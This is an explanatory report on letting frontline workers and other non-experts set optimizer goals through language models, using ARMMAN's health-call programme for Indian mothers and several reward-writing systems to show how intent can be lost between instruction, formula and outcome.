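# Setting an optimizer's goals in plain language: frontline workers and other non-experts as the authors of objectives

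## How an instruction in words becomes an optimizer's goal

An optimizer is a computer program that searches through possible decisions for the one that scores highest on a given goal. Airlines use optimizers to assign crews, hospitals to draw up rosters, and power companies to choose which generators to run. For most of the field's history, a specialist had to state the goal in mathematics or code. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now let a person type the goal in ordinary words, which software then translates. This allows people without training in mathematics or programming to set the goal, including frontline workers, such as nurses, other health workers and caseworkers, who deal directly with the people a service is for.

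### Objectives, constraints and weights

An optimizer's objective is the quantity it tries to make as large or as small as possible. A constraint is a condition the decision must meet. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form: minimize f(x), subject to g(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) = 0, where x stands for the choices to be made, f is the objective, and g and h express the constraints. In its example of a power company, x records which generating units run in each hour and how much each produces. The objective adds up running and start-up costs, and the constraints require the units to meet demand and keep some capacity in reserve. The objective and constraints together make up the specification. A requirement missing from the specification has no effect on the decision, however obvious it may be to the staff.

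An optimizer's choices depend heavily on its objective. In an invented example, a health worker has time to phone two of four women who receive recorded health messages. A call would make each of them more likely to listen.

| Woman | Chance of listening without a call | Chance with a call | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 10% | 15% | 5 |
| Bina | 20% | 30% | 10 |
| Chitra | 50% | 80% | 30 |
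| Divya | 60% | 85% | 25 |

The health worker's instruction is "help the women who need it". If that means "call the women most at risk", the calls go to Asha and Bina, for a total gain of 15 points. If it means "call the women who would benefit most from a call", they go to Chitra and Divya, for a total gain of 55. Both readings are reasonable, and the optimizer works correctly under either.

Constraints and weights allow compromises. Suppose the health worker adds that at least one call must go to a woman whose chance of listening is below 25%. This is a hard constraint, which the decision has to satisfy, and the best remaining choice is Bina and Chitra, for 40 points. An optimizer may break a soft constraint for a penalty, which someone has to set. A weight is a number that sets how much one part of an objective counts against the others. For example, each woman's score could be her gain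 plus w times her risk, where risk is her chance of not listening without a call. Chitra and Divya get the calls if w is below 0.375, Bina and Chitra if it is between 0.375 and 0.5, Asha and Chitra if it is between 0.5 and about 0.67, and Asha and Bina if it is higher. Few people could say whether w should be above or below 0.375.

Many decisions also recur. The health worker makes two more calls next week, and a woman who starts listening now may keep listening for months. For repeated decisions, the objective is a reward function, which scores each state or action, such as one point for every woman who listens in a given week. The optimizer then looks for a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that earns the largest total over time, usually with later points counting a little less. Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) model a phone programme for mothers in India this way in *A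 Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*.

### Who writes the formula

Writing specifications has been work for experts in operations research, which applies mathematics to practical decisions. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of users of Gurobi, a commercial solver (a program that carries out the search), in which 81% held advanced degrees. People who know a problem from the inside often lack the training to write it down formally. *Text2Model* (2026), a paper on modelling assistants, aims to close this gap. The usual remedy has been meetings. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) describes a slow process in which decision-makers and experts go back and forth over prototypes until the model is right, and which is open only to organizations that can afford it.

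In the newer arrangement, a text box replaces most of those meetings. A person types a description, a language model turns it into a mathematical model and then into code, and a solver runs the code and returns the best decision. The person whose instruction sets the objective is the specifier. The solver is usually the dependable step, since for many problems it can prove that the mathematical model has no better solution.

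Translation is less dependable, though it has become fairly good on tidy problems. *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 small open models on 2,634 problems from nine test collections. One mid-sized model averaged 46% when it wrote the program in a single attempt and 65% when it could run its code and revise it based on the result. The best combination of model and method reached 73%, and larger commercial models would probably do better. But the study used ready-made problems rather than people with problems of their own, and it counted an answer as correct if it matched a stored one.

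### Four steps at which intent can go missing

Intent is what the person giving the instruction wants to happen, including what they leave unsaid. It can be lost at any of four steps: when the person puts it into words, when the words become a formula, when the optimizer picks the decision that scores best on that formula, and when the decision affects people.

**From wish to words.** In *The First Step of Decision Making*, She, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a production planner who reports the factory's regular working hours but forgets the overtime already scheduled. The optimizer recommends outsourcing orders that the factory could have filled itself, because the solver has correctly solved a valid model of the wrong problem. Sometimes the person giving the instruction does not know what to mention. *SAILOR* (2026), a system that questions its users, is built on the assumption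 that they cannot tell in advance which numbers the formula requires but can supply them when asked. Drossman and colleagues point out that people also discover new requirements when they see a concrete proposal, so some preferences do not yet exist when the instruction is written.

Software can't repair every flawed problem description by reading it more carefully. Researchers used a language model to plant errors and vague phrases in existing test problems. Of the 414 descriptions in their test set, 323 lacked the information needed to repair them. GPT-5.1 reached the right answer for 37% of the descriptions, and a model the researchers had trained specifically for the task did so for 60%. The software has to ask the user for the missing facts.

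Language models mostly don't ask users about their real goals. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, note that the models tend to give a default response, and found that prompting them to ask about the user's real goal helped greatly in some of the five planning domains they tried. Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, took 100 complete problems and hid about half of the facts about goals, rules and assumptions that the visible text did not already settle. A language model played the user and answered only what the system asked. The best of four off-the-shelf models, Opus-4.8, recovered every important missing fact in 58% of cases. A method that keeps a running list of open gaps raised a different model's rate from 51% to 67.5%, but it asked about ten questions per case, while the plain version asked two or three. Unlike the simulated user,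 a nurse at the end of a shift might tire of answering questions.

Even a full description can be mistranslated into a formula. *OptArgus* (2026), a system for detecting such errors, has a category for objectives that no longer match the original intent because the formula optimizes the wrong thing, maximizes what it should minimize or the reverse, or treats a preference as mandatory. The translator may also fill a gap in the description without telling anyone. In an example from Ge and colleagues, the user does not mention whether a courier must return to the starting point, and the software assumes a round trip, which changes the constraints. *OptiMind* (2025), a project on training small models for this work, found a test problem whose stated goal was "minimizing costs and maximizing coverage area". Those two aims conflict, and any single formula that combines them needs a weight that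 nobody had stated. "Help the women who need it" presents the same problem, because the translator has to choose an interpretation.

Even when an instruction is complete and the formula matches it, the best-scoring decision can disappoint the person who gave the instruction, because people choose instructions based on how they believe the world works, and those beliefs can be wrong. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) therefore define a reward function as misspecified when an optimal policy for it fails to meet the person's expectations. In their example, a machine can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the supervisor has mixed them up. The supervisor rewards pressing the switch they believe is safe, so the machine ends up in the unsafe state. Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that in such a case no reward function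 may exist that both looks right to the supervisor and produces the outcome the supervisor wants.

Rewarding the safe state itself, where the set-up allows it, would avoid this particular problem. But everyday instructions often specify means rather than ends. A health worker who wants as many women as possible to listen, and who believes that calls help the worst-off women most, will sincerely ask for calls to those most at risk. The optimizer will then achieve a gain of 15 points when 55 were possible.

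The objective usually measures a proxy for the real aim, because that is what the data contain. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes health programmes that choose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs, because billing records are available and costs are assumed to track need. Similarly, listening to a health message is only a proxy for being healthy.

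The gains in the table are also harder to estimate than the risks. Nobody can observe the same woman both with and without a call, so estimating a gain properly takes an experiment, while an agency can often predict risk from records it already keeps. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) tests both approaches on data from five randomized trials, which covered grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches and licorice for sore throats after surgery. In most trials, people at higher risk gained more on average, so the four women are an extreme case. But gains varied a great deal for reasons that risk did not explain. When the researchers let their prediction model see part of the outcomes in advance, to simulate very good estimates, choosing people by expected gain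 did much better than choosing them by risk, even for a policymaker who cares more about the worse-off. Without that information, the model could not predict gains accurately from the data in most of the trials. A health worker who asks for calls to "those a call helps most" may therefore get a list based on poor estimates.

### Matching a formula and matching a person

To test whether a system has preserved an instruction's intent, most researchers score its result against a reference objective, a formula that they treat as the instruction's true meaning. Suppose a system interprets "help the women who need it" as meaning those at highest risk, and chooses to call Asha and Bina. It earns 15 of 55 possible points, or 27%, if the reference objective adds up gains, but full marks if the objective adds up risks.

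References can also be wrong. Xiao and colleagues had 11 experts check the standard test collections, and the experts found errors in at least 26% of the problems in one widely used set and 54% in another. An incorrect model can also produce the correct final number, since different formulas can give the same value.

Measuring whether a decision matches a real person's intent requires showing them the decision and asking, or watching what they change. Simulated people are a common compromise. Drossman and colleagues generated nearly 3,500 conversations about start times for ten San Francisco schools, with a language model playing principals, parents and officials. Each character had a hidden formula that scored every possible timetable. Conversations reached the best timetable 65% of the time, against 17% for a single exchange in which the character tried to say everything at once. This is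 good evidence for using conversation, but it still measures a match with a reference objective, because the hidden formula was complete before the conversation began and nothing in the conversation could change it.

Such scores can differ greatly from human judgment even in customer service, where the tasks are simpler than optimization. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks that normally use simulated customers. An automatic rule passed or failed each run by comparing the final database with the expected one. The participants judged 70.6% of the failed runs to be successes, and 33% of the passed runs to be failures or only partial successes. These results don't show who was right, since a customer can be happy with the wrong booking and a rigid rule can reject a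 good alternative. The participants were also acting out written instructions, so the wishes they expressed were not their own.

Simulated users resemble some people less than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared success rates with simulated and real users on shopping tasks. The average gap was about 12 percentage points for American speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among participants aged 18 to 34, the gap was widest for Indians and AAVE speakers, at 19 points. This adds uncertainty about how well a system for Indian health workers will perform if it has only been tried with simulated ones.

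### Why frontline workers, and what could go wrong

The argument for letting frontline workers set an optimizer's goals starts with their local knowledge. A health worker may know things that no database records, such as that Bina's phone belongs to her husband or that the road to a village has washed out. Priorities also change. Behari and colleagues observe that public health planners often need to redirect help towards particular groups, but most earlier systems of the kind they study have a fixed objective that takes considerable expert effort to change. A small charity or a district clinic has no engineer to make such a change.

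Letting people help set a tool's goals may also make them more willing to accept it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* warns that frontline decision-makers who disagree with a tool's goals may ignore it. Drossman and colleagues recount that an attempt to optimize school hours in Boston failed because the people concerned felt excluded, whereas in San Francisco researchers gave principals, parents and officials interactive tools for exploring the trade-offs. Advocates of participatory design, in which the people affected by a technology help decide what it does, have long made a similar argument.

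Three worries recur. The first is ambiguity, like that separating 15 points from 55. The second is misplaced trust. The solver returns an exact answer that is optimal for its formula, but a person who cannot read the formula can judge the answer by little except how reasonable it looks. The third is power over other people's share, because the person typing the instruction is usually not one of the beneficiaries, who receive or fail to receive what the system allocates. The health worker's wording determines whether Asha gets a call, and a system could carry out the health worker's intent exactly without anyone having asked Asha.

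## Health workers' calls to mothers in India

ARMMAN is an Indian non-profit that works to improve the health of poor mothers and their babies. Its mMitra programme sends pregnant women and new mothers automated voice messages of a minute or two, with advice suited to the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, report that roughly 22% drop out within three months. Some don't see why they should keep listening, and others can use a phone only occasionally.

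A live call from a health worker can bring some of these women back, but there are far too few calls for everyone. According to *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025), about 200,000 women are in the programme at any one time, and ARMMAN has enough staff for 1,000 live calls a week. At that rate it would take almost four years to call everyone once, and the messages stop a year after the birth. The optimizer decides who gets these extra calls. Any woman can also request a call by ringing ARMMAN and hanging up, and the automated messages continue whether or not anyone calls her.

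### Choosing whom to call

The optimizer, SAHELI, treats the problem as a restless multi-armed bandit. The term "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler with many machines and few coins has to decide which machines to play. Here each woman is a machine, or "arm", and each call is a coin. The bandit is "restless" because women's habits change even when nobody calls them.

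In the model described in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021), a woman is "engaging" in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and "not engaging" otherwise. Each week she is either called or not, and a budget limits the number of calls. Each woman has four probabilities of engaging the next week, from either state, with and without a call. The reward function is R(s) = s, where s is 1 for a woman who is engaging and 0 for one who is not, so every woman's listening counts equally in the objective.

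Finding the best calling plan for thousands of women would take too much computation, so SAHELI uses a shortcut that the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed in 1988. In this method, the planner earns an imaginary bonus for not calling a woman. Her Whittle index is the bonus that would make calling and not calling her equally good, and the women with the highest indices get that week's calls. In the earlier example of Asha, Bina, Chitra and Divya, if each call affects only the following week, ranking the women by index is the same as ranking them by gain, so Chitra and Divya would get the calls.

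The index also depends on how long a call's effect lasts. Suppose two women aren't listening, and a call would raise each one's chance of listening next week from 10% to 40%. Once she starts, the first woman has a 90% chance of listening again the week after, while the second has a 30% chance. For the first woman, the advantage of having started shrinks by a factor of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 each week, so it adds up to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 weeks of listening. For the second, it adds up to 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 weeks. If later weeks count in full, their indices are 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and 0.3 × 1.25 = 0.375, so the first woman ranks well above the second.

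These probabilities have to come from data, but few women have ever received a call. Mate and colleagues pooled the records of 4,238 women, sorted the women into 40 clusters by how they behaved without calls, and assigned each new woman to a cluster based on details such as her age, education and income.

They then tested the system on 23,003 women for seven weeks. One group received no extra calls. In a second group, health workers called about 225 women a week chosen by the optimizer, and in a third they called the same number in rotation. Verma and colleagues report that the optimizer's group lost 32% less engagement than the group without extra calls. Calling in rotation reduced the loss by only 5%, which could easily be chance. The direct comparison between the optimizer and rotation was less conclusive, because a difference that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two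 methods worked equally well.

A later trial with 9,000 women compared two ways of training the prediction model. The original method, which trains the model to predict accurately, prevented 10% of the loss. A newer method, which trains it directly to make good calling decisions, prevented 31%. SAHELI went into regular use in April 2022 and has since served more than 350,000 mothers.

The objective measures listening rather than health, and *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions on Health* (2024) noted that nobody had yet shown a link between the optimizer's calls and what mothers did. ARMMAN has since interviewed 1,554 women about three months after their due dates. About 31% of those who had received calls were taking calcium pills, compared with 24% of similar women who had not. For iron pills, it was 28% compared with 23%, a difference that could be due to chance.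 The interviews covered a range of health topics, and Verma and colleagues report improvements on three questions, so the evidence for better health behaviour is encouraging but modest.

ARMMAN and the researchers, not the health workers, set the objective beforehand. Each week, a mobile app gives the health workers a list of names based on that objective.

### From an instruction to a calling policy

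ARMMAN sometimes wants to favour particular groups, for example when it expands into a new region. The Decision-Language Model of Behari and colleagues is meant to rewrite the reward function from a typed instruction, without an expert. It adapts an approach from robotics, where systems such as Eureka already used language models to write reward functions.

One of their test instructions is "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution." A person only has to write this sentence. The software puts it in a longer prompt with some coding rules, a worked example, and a list of the facts, or features, that the formula may use. ARMMAN's data contain 43 features for each woman, and the prompt lists 36 of them, all yes-or-no entries. These cover her age band, language, education, income bracket and preferred hours for calls, who owns the phone, and which organization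 registered her.

A language model, here Google's Gemini Pro, then writes candidate reward functions, each a single line of code. In one published run, the first candidate was 3s + 4s × (aged 31 to 60). A woman under 31 who listens earns 3 points, and an older one earns 7. The second, 0.1s + 2s × (aged 41 to 60), gives 0.1 points for a listener under 41 and 2.1 for an older one.

It is hard to tell from a formula alone what calls it will lead to, so the software tests each one. It trains a calling policy by trial and error on 48 simulated women, drawn at random from the data, whose behaviour follows probabilities estimated from real listening records. It then runs the policy and tabulates the share of all weeks of listening that came from each age band, income bracket, language group and so on. Women aged 51 to 60 accounted for 28.2% of the listening with the first formula and 31.7% with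 the second.

Finally, the language model receives the instruction again, with the candidates and their tables, and picks the best match. In this run it picked the second formula, which had done more for the oldest women. The choice goes back into the prompt as an example, and the model writes two more candidates. Behari and colleagues call this loop reflection. They used two rounds with two candidates each, and the software had no access to the reference objective during the process.

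### Scores against the researchers' formulas

The researchers tested 16 instructions in a simulation based on seven weeks of data from 7,668 mothers. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) reports that health workers called these women in rotation. This makes the effect of calls easier to estimate, because the choice of whom to call didn't depend on who seemed likely to respond. But only about 20% of the women received a call, so there was little direct evidence of a call's effect on any one of them.

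For each instruction the researchers wrote a reference objective and scored the system's policy against it:

score = (R − R_random) / (R_reference − R_random)

R is the reward the policy earns under the reference objective. Calling women at random scores 0, and a policy trained directly on the reference objective scores 1. The average scores over 200 runs per instruction were as follows.

| Method | Average score |
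|---|---|
| Old fixed objective, which values all women's listening equally | 0.57 |
| Decision-Language Model without reflection | 0.87 |
| Decision-Language Model with reflection | 0.93 |

The paper's results for individual instructions average slightly less, at 0.85 and 0.92. With reflection, scores ranged from 0.74 for favouring women with little education to 0.99 for favouring the oldest. Reflection improved scores by a statistically significant amount on 8 of the 16 instructions, and the average score fell on 4.

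The result is good for a 2024 system built on an early model. A single sentence moved the policy most of the way from the old objective to the new one. But the scores depend on how the researchers wrote their references, and some of their choices are questionable.

All 16 instructions include a request for a "slight" preference, and all 16 reference objectives have the form 0.1s + 2s × (member of the favoured group). A listening woman in the group is therefore worth 2.1 points and any other listening woman 0.1, a ratio of 21 to 1 that few people would call slight. For the instruction about the oldest women, one of the model's formulas after reflection was s + 0.2s × (aged 51 to 60). This is arguably closer to the instruction's wording than the reference is, because it makes an older listener worth 1.2 points and a younger listener worth 1 point.

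The worked example in the prompt also used the weights 0.1 and 2. The model could therefore copy the weights that the researchers would use to score it, which may have raised the results. In real use, the prompt wouldn't contain the weight that a health worker means by "slightly".

How the groups are defined is also open to dispute. When the instruction is to favour the bottom 12.5% of incomes, the reference objective rewards women in the 0 to 5,000 bracket but not those in the separate bracket for no income. When the instruction is to favour "the oldest", it counts only women aged 51 to 60, though a health worker in a programme for expectant and new mothers might well mean women over 35.

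### The "technically challenged" instruction

The hardest of the 16 instructions, which the researchers labelled "technically challenged", is to "infer technical challenges in reaching the phone" that might put a woman at risk, and to give such women slight preference. The researchers took it to refer to women whose phone belongs to their husband or another family member. The language model produced several other interpretations.

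| Origin of the formula | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Researchers' reference objective | 0.1s + 2s × (husband's phone or family phone) |
| Model without reflection | 0.1s + 1.5s × (illiterate or husband's phone or prefers evening calls) |
| Model with reflection | 0.1s + 2s × (husband's phone and registered by an NGO, ARMMAN or a health centre) |
| A published run, first candidate | 0.1s + 2s × (aged 31 to 50 and (aged 51 to 60 or husband's phone or family phone)) |
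| The same run, second candidate | s × (5 if aged 10 to 20 + 4 if aged 21 to 30 + 3 if she speaks Gujarati + 2 if family phone + 1) |

The formula without reflection is a reasonable guess, although illiteracy shouldn't stop anyone from hearing a voice message. The formula with reflection is less precise than it looks. In Behari and colleagues' outcome tables, the three kinds of registering organization together account for all of the listening, so requiring one of them excludes nobody. In effect, the formula only favors women who use their husband's phone. It gives no priority to women who use another relative's phone, although they are half of the reference definition.

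The last two formulas come from a run for which the researchers also published the tables. The first formula contains an impossible condition, being both 31 to 50 and 51 to 60 years old. In effect, it favours women aged 31 to 50 who don't own the phone. The second mostly rewards being young. A person comparing the two would probably prefer the first, but the model chose the second.

The tables gave the model little basis for choosing between the formulas. Women without their own phone accounted for 65.3% of the listening under the first formula and 66.2% under the second. By that measure the model made the better choice, but a difference of about one percentage point among 48 simulated women may be just noise. The tables also count weeks when a woman would have listened without a call, which makes the effect of changing the calls harder to see. Behari and colleagues conclude that an instruction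 this ambiguous may need more input from a person.

They also compared the features in the model's formulas with those in the reference, measuring precision (the share of the model's features that also appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's features that the model included). For "technically challenged", average precision was 0.04 without reflection and 0.06 with it, so almost none of the features the model used were in the reference.

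In Behari and colleagues' results, the precision of the model's formulas was below 0.55 on 8 of the 16 instructions, with or without reflection, and 0.78 or higher on the other eight. Precision was therefore not consistently high, although they write that the formulas had "consistently high precision and recall". Some of the low figures are less serious than they look, because a formula that fits the instruction can still have a precision of only 0.5 if it rewards two neighbouring age bands and the reference rewards one.

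Another instruction, plainly worded, was to favor women who don't own their phone. Precision was 0.07 to 0.11 and recall 0.11 to 0.17, yet the policy scored 0.97 after reflection. This may be because the model often wrote "not the woman's own phone", which uses a different feature from "husband's phone or family phone" but picks out the same women. A check that compares lists of features would count this as a complete failure.

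The "technically challenged" instruction scored 0.79 without reflection and 0.92 with it. Part of that score did not depend on the instruction, because the old fixed objective, which ignores it, scored 0.64. Correlated features probably account for much of the rest, as Behari and colleagues suggest. For example, if 30 of 100 women share a phone, 40 prefer evening calls, and 24 do both, a formula that favours women who prefer evening calls, without mentioning phones, would give 60% of its calls to women who share a phone, compared with 30% for random calling. If every call did equal good and only calls to women who share a phone counted, the formula would score (60 − 30)/(100 − 30), or about 0.43, without using any correct feature.

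The score is an average, so it doesn't show which women lose out. Bina, whose phone belongs to her husband, would get no priority under that formula if she preferred morning calls. Sixteen women with their own phones would get priority by accident. The correlation might also be weaker in another district, and a new region is where ARMMAN would want to change its priorities.

### Researchers as specifiers

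The researchers, not health workers, wrote the 16 simulated instructions and the reference objectives. They worked with ARMMAN to keep the instructions close to what its health experts want. The scores measure agreement with the researchers' formulas. Nobody asked a health worker what she meant by an instruction, or whether the resulting list of calls was what she had in mind.

People who had seen the list of features wrote these instructions, and the wording reflects that. One instruction mentions the bottom 12.5% of the "income_bracket distribution", and another asks for women who prefer calls before 10:30 and have registered at an NGO. A health worker's request might concern something that isn't on the list. "Technical challenges in reaching the phone" could easily mean a village with poor reception or a phone that is often switched off, and the list contains neither. The language model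 has to express every request using the 36 features, and nothing in the process requires it to report that none of them fits.

ARMMAN deliberately doesn't collect caste or religion, so no formula can refer to them directly. But an instruction about a caste group could still produce a formula based on language, education or income, and the person who typed the instruction might not realize that the software had substituted them for caste.

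All the tests were simulations, and all the instructions were in English. Behari and colleagues write that any deployment would first need testing in Indian languages, a field trial and approval from ethics boards. CeRAI's *LLM-based Fine Tuning of Restless Multi-armed Bandits for Public Health*, a research project at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, aims to find out whether such a system treats people fairly when instructions are in other languages, including ones with little text for training models.

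Gemini Pro is now several generations old, and a current model would probably avoid mistakes such as the impossible age condition. But even a better model can't determine what the health worker meant by "technical challenges" unless she explains it when asked or objects after seeing the consequences.

### A dashboard, and translators that charities can run themselves

In *PRIORITY2REWARD* (2025), Verma, Nguyen and colleagues presented a dashboard that would let health workers see those consequences. The user types a preference, such as one for low-income and older women, and the software generates four candidate formulas in the background. It simulates each one ten times over 12 weeks, with 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week. It is about five times as fast as the original system because it uses the Whittle index instead of trial-and-error training and reuses earlier calculations when two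 formulas give the same reward for many of the women.

The dashboard shows the chosen formulas and two sets of charts. One set shows which groups would receive the calls and the other shows which would listen, a distinction the earlier tables did not make. Both include the result of the old fixed objective for comparison. This is an improvement for someone who can't read a reward function, since she can see that her instruction would, for example, halve the calls to women under 20. But the charts only break the results down by features in the data, so they can't reveal that the software doesn't account for poor reception. The paper is a demonstration with simulated mothers and reports no study in which health workers used the dashboard, so it is unknown whether they would notice a wrong formula.

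Another line of work tries to replace the large commercial language model. A charity may not want to send sensitive data to an outside company, and repeated rounds of simulation are slow. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a small open model, Phi-3 Mini, to write the reward functions directly. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely.

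In this experiment, the preferences came from the language model GPT-4o-mini rather than from people, although the paper describes the system as guided by human preferences. The researchers started with 190 instructions similar to the earlier 16. For each instruction, GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 candidate formulas, and the researchers simulated the results and formed 50 pairs of formulas, for 9,500 pairs in all. GPT-4o-mini then compared each pair ten times. The researchers don't regard its verdicts as fully reliable, because it has to work out from tables of outcomes which formula better fits a vague sentence.

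The researchers' variant, DPO-PRO, makes training less sensitive to such doubtful votes, in effect by penalizing the model for being confident when the judge's votes are split. Let q be the share of votes for formula A. The method assumes that the true share could differ from q by as much as √(ρ × q × (1 − q)), where ρ sets the degree of caution. It then trains on the value in that range that least supports the formula the model currently favours. If A wins six votes out of ten and ρ is 0.1, the range runs from roughly 0.45 to 0.75, and a model that already favours A is trained as if A had narrowly lost. If A wins all ten votes, the range has zero width and training proceeds as usual.

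The Decision-Language Model, running on the newer Gemini 2.0, earned the highest average reward, 6,073, measured against reference objectives from the 2024 work. Policies from DPO-PRO earned between 5,531 and 5,797, depending on ρ, and those from ordinary DPO earned 5,465. The small model is much faster because it writes its formula without any simulation, while the Decision-Language Model takes longer as the number of women grows. When the researchers flipped preferences with a probability of 30%, DPO-PRO still outperformed ordinary DPO, and every trained model earned more than it had without the added errors. The researchers suspect that the original judgments were already so unreliable that some extra noise kept the models from memorizing them.

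*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, used a larger model, Llama 3 8B, and suggests that DPO-PRO does worse than ordinary DPO when no errors are added. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' policies with those from the training data. Without added errors, it chose the trained model's policy in 55% of cases for ordinary DPO and 35% for DPO-PRO. With added errors, the figures were 45% and 64%. GPT-4o-mini had also supplied the training preferences, so these percentages reflect agreement with that model more than agreement with health workers.

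Kim and colleagues also published some of the formulas. For an instruction to favour midday calls to women registered with an NGO, ordinary DPO produced a bonus for two time slots, one starting at 10:30 and one at 12:30. DPO-PRO rewarded only the later slot:

s + 3 × (prefers the 12:30 slot and registered with an NGO)

The researchers call this the more cautious reading. It is narrower, but a health worker who thinks of 11:30 as midday would find it wrong.

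A bigger problem is that the formula, as printed, doesn't multiply the bonus by s, so a woman in the favoured group earns 3 points every week whether or not she listens and whether or not anyone calls her. Because no call can change that amount, the Whittle indices, and therefore the calls, would be the same as under the old objective. The researchers may have shortened the formula for publication, but their sample prompt for the judge includes another candidate with no term for listening, so formulas of this kind did come up. To most readers, "s plus 3 for the favoured group" looks like a faithful translation of the instruction, but the mistake would be visible on a dashboard like PRIORITY2REWARD, because the calls would match those under the old formula.

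None of the papers on these systems reports a health worker using one, in the field or in a study. In their 2026 account of the five-year project, Verma and colleagues mention steering by language model only as follow-up research. The deployed reward function they describe still gives one point for each woman who listens.

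## One instruction, several groups: trade-offs and side effects

A health worker might tell the calling programme to "prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries". *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) uses this instruction to show how one sentence can contain two goals. The number of calls is fixed, so each call to a woman in one group leaves one fewer for the other group.

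Suppose that, of the four women in the earlier example, Asha and Bina have low incomes, Divya is the only older woman, and Chitra is neither poor nor old. Under the old objective, the two calls go to Chitra and Divya. The health worker then asks for priority for low-income women only, and the software counts a low-income listener's gain four times as much as anyone else's. The weighted gains are 20 for Asha, 40 for Bina, 30 for Chitra and 25 for Divya, so Bina and Chitra get the calls. Divya loses hers, although the health worker did not mention older women, and the total unweighted gain falls from 55 points to 40.

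If the health worker adds "and older beneficiaries" with the same fourfold weight, Divya's gain counts as 100. Divya and Bina then get the calls, and Chitra loses hers. Asha still gets no call despite her low income. To call both low-income women, the optimizer would have to drop Divya, the only older woman.

Even the word "and" has two readings. Verma and colleagues give two formulas for an instruction of this kind, which here would be:

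- s × (low income) × (older)
- s × (low income) + s × (older)

The multiplied version gives a point only for a listener who is both poor and older. None of the four women is both, so every list of calls would score zero. The added version gives one point for each group a listener belongs to, so it gives nothing for Chitra, who is in neither.

The Decision-Language Model leaves such choices to the language model. Verma and colleagues plotted the candidate formulas by how much each group benefited, and found that the model's choices varied unpredictably and that some clearly favoured one group. Many were not Pareto-optimal, meaning that another available formula was better for one group without being worse for the other. Instructions with a single priority had side effects too. When the instruction was to prioritize women with low incomes, the chosen formula raised listening among them but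 lowered it among highly educated women, which the user might not know about or want.

### A score for each part of the instruction

Verma and colleagues built the Social Choice Language Model to deal with this by separating writing formulas from choosing one. As in the Decision-Language Model, Gemini Pro writes four candidates in each of five rounds of reflection. The system keeps all 20, and a separate program, the adjudicator, chooses one. The name comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The system treats each part of the instruction, or clause, as a voter.

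For each clause, the Decision-Language Model first writes a formula for that clause alone. The adjudicator simulates the calls that each of the 20 candidates would lead to, and measures the reward they would earn under the clause's formula:

score = (reward with the candidate − reward with the old objective) / reward with the old objective

If the low-income formula yields 100 points under the old objective and 109 under a candidate, the candidate scores 9% on that clause. In a quicker variant, a language model rates each candidate from 1 to 5 instead.

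How each clause is interpreted therefore still depends on the language model. In one of the published examples, Gemini Pro was given "Focus on the young mothers by age" and mistakenly wrote a formula that rewards women whose schooling ended between the sixth and ninth grades. If it made the same mistake in the formula for scoring a clause, the adjudicator would favour candidates that help the wrong women.

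### Sum, product or minimum

The user chooses a welfare rule, which combines the scores for the clauses into one number. The rules come from a family called the generalized p-mean. For l clauses with scores s₁ to s_l, it is

f_p = ((s₁^p + … + s_l^p) / l)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, which ranks candidates in the same order as the sum. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks them by the product of their scores. As p falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the lowest score. Economists call these rules utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian.

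Suppose a lopsided candidate scores 9 on one clause and 1 on the other, while an even candidate scores 4 on both.

| Rule | p | Lopsided (9, 1) | Even (4, 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 5 | 4 | Lopsided |
| Product | 0 | 3 | 4 | Even |
| Minimum | −∞ | 1 | 4 | Even |

The choice changes at p = 0.5, where the lopsided candidate gets ((3 + 1)/2)² = 4, the same as the even one. The user can also give each clause its own weight, which means choosing more numbers.

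The p-mean is defined only for positive scores, but a candidate that does worse than the old objective on a clause gets a negative score. Under the product rule, a candidate that hurts both groups, with scores of −2 and −3, would beat one that helps both, with scores of 5 and 1, because the products are 6 and 5. A program using this rule has to shift or exclude negative scores first.

The scores are also only estimates. Verma and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss, again for positive scores. If every estimate lies between α and 1/α times the true score, for some α of at most 1, then the relative regret (the fraction of the best candidate's true p-mean lost by relying on the estimates) is at most 1 − α². For α = 0.9, the limit is 1 − 0.81, or 19%. In the worst case, the best candidate has a true p-mean of 100 and another has 81, but both are estimated at 90, so the adjudicator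 may pick the worse one.

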